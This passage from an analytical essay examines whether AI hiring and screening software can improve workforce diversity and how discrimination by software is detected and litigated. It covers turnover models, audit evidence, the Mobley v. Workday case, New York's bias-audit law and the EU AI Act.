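Even a large change in hiring takes years to show up in the workforce. Suppose that women make up 20% of a workforce of constant size, and that a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women leave each year. If women's share of hires rises from 20% to 30%, their share of the workforce after one year is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%

Each year closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 30%, so after n years women's share, in per cent, is

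30 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ

This gives about 24% after five years and 26.5% after ten. Changing the assumptions can slow progress or limit how far it goes:

| Assumptions | After one year | After five years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are 30% of hires and 10% of staff leave each year | 21.0% | 24.1% | 30.0% |
| As above, but only 8% leave | 20.8% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| Women are 30% of hires, but 15% of women and 10% of men leave | 20.3% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
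| Women are 23.7% of hires and 10% of staff leave | 20.4% | 21.5% | 23.7% |

In the second row, the employer's new screening tool also makes everyone stay 25% longer, about the improvement Hoffman and colleagues found. Longer stays save the employer money but leave fewer vacancies through which the workforce can change.

In the third row, women's higher leaving rate cancels most of the eventual gain from better hiring. The long-run ratio of women to men in the workforce equals the ratio of women to men among hires, multiplied by men's leaving rate and divided by women's leaving rate. In this row, that is (30 / 70) × (10 / 15), or about 0.29 women for each man.

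The last row shows what removing a large screening penalty might achieve. Raising women's share of hires from 20% to 30% would require a 71% rise in their chance of being hired relative to men's. The racial gap at the worst-graded firms in Kline, Rose and Walters' audit was much smaller: white applicants got 24% more contacts. Removing a penalty of that size would raise a group's share of hires from 20% to about 23.7%, provided the later stages of hiring stayed the same.

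Screening tools can affect diversity much sooner in call centres or shops, where turnover is high, than in organisations where people stay for decades. The median hire at the firms Hoffman and colleagues studied stayed 99 days. If half of a workforce left every three months, a rise in women's share of hires from 20% to 30% would bring their share of the workforce to about 29% within a year.

### What screening cannot reach

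Screening can select only from the people who apply. At the technology companies that Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied, women were 23% of applicants for the engineering jobs in the simulation. A screen that passed men and women at equal rates would leave that share unchanged. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite research that found women avoid applying for male-dominated jobs because they expect discrimination. Telling applicants that AI will assess them might help, but as noted earlier, the one experiment in which this kept more women in the process has not been reproduced in a larger one.

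Software can also affect who applies by recommending people for recruiters to approach. The Danish data suggest that this could widen a gap. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top picks, women would have heard about vacancies at only 0.70 times the rate men did. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs. Recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85% of job categories, so the imbalance was not limited to traditionally male jobs.

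Fairer hiring does not guarantee fair pay either. In Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo's tests, older language models favoured women in hiring, but most models offered women lower pay. An employer that used one model for both hiring and pay could narrow its diversity gap while widening its pay gap. The tests used hypothetical decisions, so they show a risk but not what employers' pay software does.

Promotion determines whether a more diverse intake reaches senior jobs. If women make up 30% of junior staff but managers promote them at 80% of men's rate, women receive only about 25.5% of promotions. In the study by Benson and co-authors mentioned earlier, managers underrated women's potential, which shows how such a gap can arise even after fair hiring. Li, Raymond and Bergman found a link between exploration scores and promotions. This is some evidence that their model picked capable people, but it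 doesn't show that using it would narrow a promotion gap between groups.

The evidence on retention is better, but it mostly concerns employees as a whole. The job test that Autor and Scarborough studied lengthened employment about equally for Black and white workers, so it helped the retailer keep staff without narrowing any racial gap in retention. Jabarian and Henkel do not break down their main results on retention after AI interviews by group.

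Houser also expects diversity to improve retention by changing a company's culture. At a firm with 10% annual turnover, even the large improvement in hiring assumed above would raise women's share of the workforce by only about one percentage point a year. The first women hired would therefore spend several years in a workplace much like the old one, and if they left faster than men, the culture might never change.

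## Whether discrimination by software is easier to detect and correct

Houser's case for software holds even if the software is biased, as long as people can find and correct its bias more easily than a recruiter's. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make a legal argument from this idea in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), claiming that software can make discrimination much easier to prove, provided the law requires companies to keep the evidence and open it to inspection.

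### Asking a model what it would have done

A recruiter accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one applicant seemed better than another. An investigator cannot make the recruiter forget the applications and judge them again with the names changed. With a model, the investigator can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes. The investigator can also check which data the developer used and which outcome the model had to predict. The investigator has to run the model as well as read its code, because in general the only way to learn what an algorithm will do is to run it.

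Kleinberg and colleagues see the main task as working out where a gap comes from. Suppose a model passes 30% of men and 20% of women. An investigator switches the sex on every application and no score changes, so the model does not use sex directly. She then retrains it to predict sales instead of managers' reviews, and women's pass rate rises to 25% while men's stays at 30%. Half the gap came from the choice of what to predict. Adding work samples that the developer had left out raises women's rate to 27%. The remaining three points may reflect real differences between the applicants, or a fault that these tests missed. The share of the gap assigned to each cause can also depend on the order in which she makes the changes.

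The audits of language models support the claim that discrimination by software is easier to detect. Kline, Rose and Walters had to send employers fictitious applications for a year and a half to measure name discrimination, while Gao and colleagues could test the models directly. Software's records can also reveal bias in the people who use it by showing when they overrode it. At the Swedish food retailer, the algorithm's list of who had qualified let researchers see that recruiters were rejecting people with non-European names.

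Rerunning a model reveals unequal treatment and unequal selection rates, but it does not solve the selective labels problem, because the employer in the example has sales figures only for the people it hired. An employer that rents a language model also cannot retrain it, and cannot repeat last year's decisions if the vendor has since replaced the version that made them.

Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make all of this available for experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

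### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and is close to the first of the three senses of bias. It covers accurate generalisations as well as prejudice, so an employer may not score women lower because women leave sooner on average, even if that is true.

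An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. Disparate impact arises when a practice that looks neutral, such as a written test, disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. Applicants start such a case by showing a difference in selection rates, often judged by the four-fifths rule, but that difference does not decide the case. Even if the employer justifies the practice, applicants can win by showing that it refused an alternative that would have met its needs and excluded fewer members of the group.

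Software should make that last step easier. A developer can fit many models to the same data and compare their accuracy and selection rates, which an employer can't do with recruiters. Pymetrics did much the same before releasing a model.

There are two common defences of the disparate impact rule, and software affects them differently. The first is that the rule catches hidden prejudice that nobody could prove directly. This defence is somewhat weaker if investigators can establish from the records what a model was built to do. The second is that practices that hold back disadvantaged groups need a strong justification whatever the motive, and this applies equally to a transparent model and a recruiter whose reasoning is opaque.

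### Access to evidence in *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US lawsuit over hiring software shows how hard it can be to get evidence of discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs also allege that the tools learn from employers' existing workforces and may reproduce their biases. They argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black institution on Mobley's résumé, could have been a proxy for his race. Workday disputes the claim about training. It says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

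No court has found that the tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern which claims can proceed and what evidence the plaintiffs can obtain. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact. In May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that at that stage she was assessing whether the complaint contained "substantial allegations" that the applicants were in a similar position, not whether the allegations were true.

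In March 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the age claims, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026). HR Dive reported that Workday had pointed out that two federal appeals courts do not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. In June Lin allowed claims under California law, holding that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The latest ruling listed on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, reported on 6 July 2026, denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age question.

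The disputes over evidence matter more for Kleinberg and colleagues' argument. In 2025 the plaintiffs asked for data on the group membership of the people in Workday's bias evaluations. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this, according to the order reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results in their work. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), because its contracts say that the customers own that data.

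Workday did have to give the plaintiffs the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to a summary by PYMNTS. An earlier order required it to name the employers that used its HiredScore tool, as People Matters' *Workday ordered to name customers who used AI hiring tech* reported. But the company that runs a model, the employer that holds the applicants' records and the lawyers who supervise the model's testing can each have their own reason to withhold part of the evidence. Without privilege, a company might stop testing because it would have to give its opponents every test, but privilege also means that a vendor can know of a gap that applicants have no way to see.

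In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, by then more than 15,000 people, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of far larger classes. It argued that there was no evidence its AI features had scored or screened most of the 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it.

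Workday added that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence either way. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, or roughly 8%. If a tool cut older applicants' chances from 8% to 6%, they would still report mostly rejections from both groups of employers. Detecting the difference would require comparing selection rates by age. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

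Pymetrics agreed to open its records to Bommasani and colleagues, which made their study much easier. The study supports the claim that investigators can examine software far more thoroughly than they can examine recruiters. But it depended on the vendor's consent, which an applicant who suspects discrimination is unlikely to get.

### What New York's audits measure

New York City tried to make data on bias in automated hiring tools public. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use these tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

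These audits may miss important gaps because the city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling hid most of the gaps in Pymetrics' records. The law does not require the auditor to check whether the scores predict job performance. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices from 13. The law covers only tools that replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, uses a tool the law does not cover, or uses no such tool at all.

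In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of published audits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

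An employer with a low impact ratio may think it safer not to publish it. The penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so they could add up for an employer that the city caught. But enforcement is weak, and publishing the ratio would give rejected applicants evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit.

### Using race or sex to correct a model

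An employer that finds a gap risks a disparate treatment claim if it closes the gap with a model that uses race or sex to score applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the algorithm that builds a model from the finished model that scores applicants. A developer can use race and sex data while building the model, to measure selection rates and choose between versions, and still withhold both from the finished model, as Pymetrics did.

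A model would sometimes be more accurate if its data included race. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose recommendation letters underrate students from one racial group. If students from that group with a letter rated 6 do as well at college as other students with a 7, a model without data on race will underrate them, because it must treat every 6 alike. With that data, the model can learn to add a point to their rating. An employer could correct biased references in the same way if it had a fair measure of later performance to compare them with.

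Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race or sex. That would probably rule out separate cut-offs for men and women on a scored assessment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few minority firefighters had qualified. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results for that reason was disparate treatment unless the city had strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

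The firefighters had already taken the exam. A developer who compares several models before anyone applies runs less risk than an employer that changes its model after seeing which applicants passed, because no applicant has yet earned a result for the employer to take away.

Li, Raymond and Bergman's exploring model selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, even without demographic inputs. The version that used those inputs had a much larger effect, but it also exposes an employer to a greater risk of a lawsuit, which limits how much of the possible gain in diversity the employer can safely pursue.

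Kleinberg and colleagues point out that greater accuracy can help disadvantaged groups without any such correction. In earlier research on New York courts, they estimated that better predictions could in principle let judges jail 42% fewer defendants before trial without increasing crime. Most of the benefit would go to Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up about 90% of those in jail. Hiring offers less scope for this because better rankings change who gets jobs but not how many jobs there are.

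### Who has to act on a gap

The threat of a disparate impact case is the main legal reason for a US employer to look for gaps and close them. The federal government has largely stopped making that threat. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to end the use of disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. That September, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to close its pending disparate impact charges by the end of the month, according to an internal memo.

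The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley and the others are doing. But reduced federal enforcement makes gaps harder to find and punish. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, whereas private plaintiffs must first file a lawsuit and then argue over each category of evidence.

Some states have moved the other way. California's civil rights regulations have applied to automated hiring systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep these systems' data for four years, which meets part of Kleinberg and colleagues' first condition. They do not require a bias audit, but a court weighing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how thorough and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that finds a gap and ignores it may therefore be worse off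 than one that corrects it. An employer that wants credit for its tests would also find it hard to keep them secret. Mills describes a similar provision in Connecticut, where the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but using an automated tool is not itself a defence.

The European Union's AI Act puts more of the duty on the companies that build the tools. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, so developers must examine their training data for likely biases, take steps to correct them, and design the system to keep logs. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have reportedly been postponed. The European Commission had proposed delaying them for hiring systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest.
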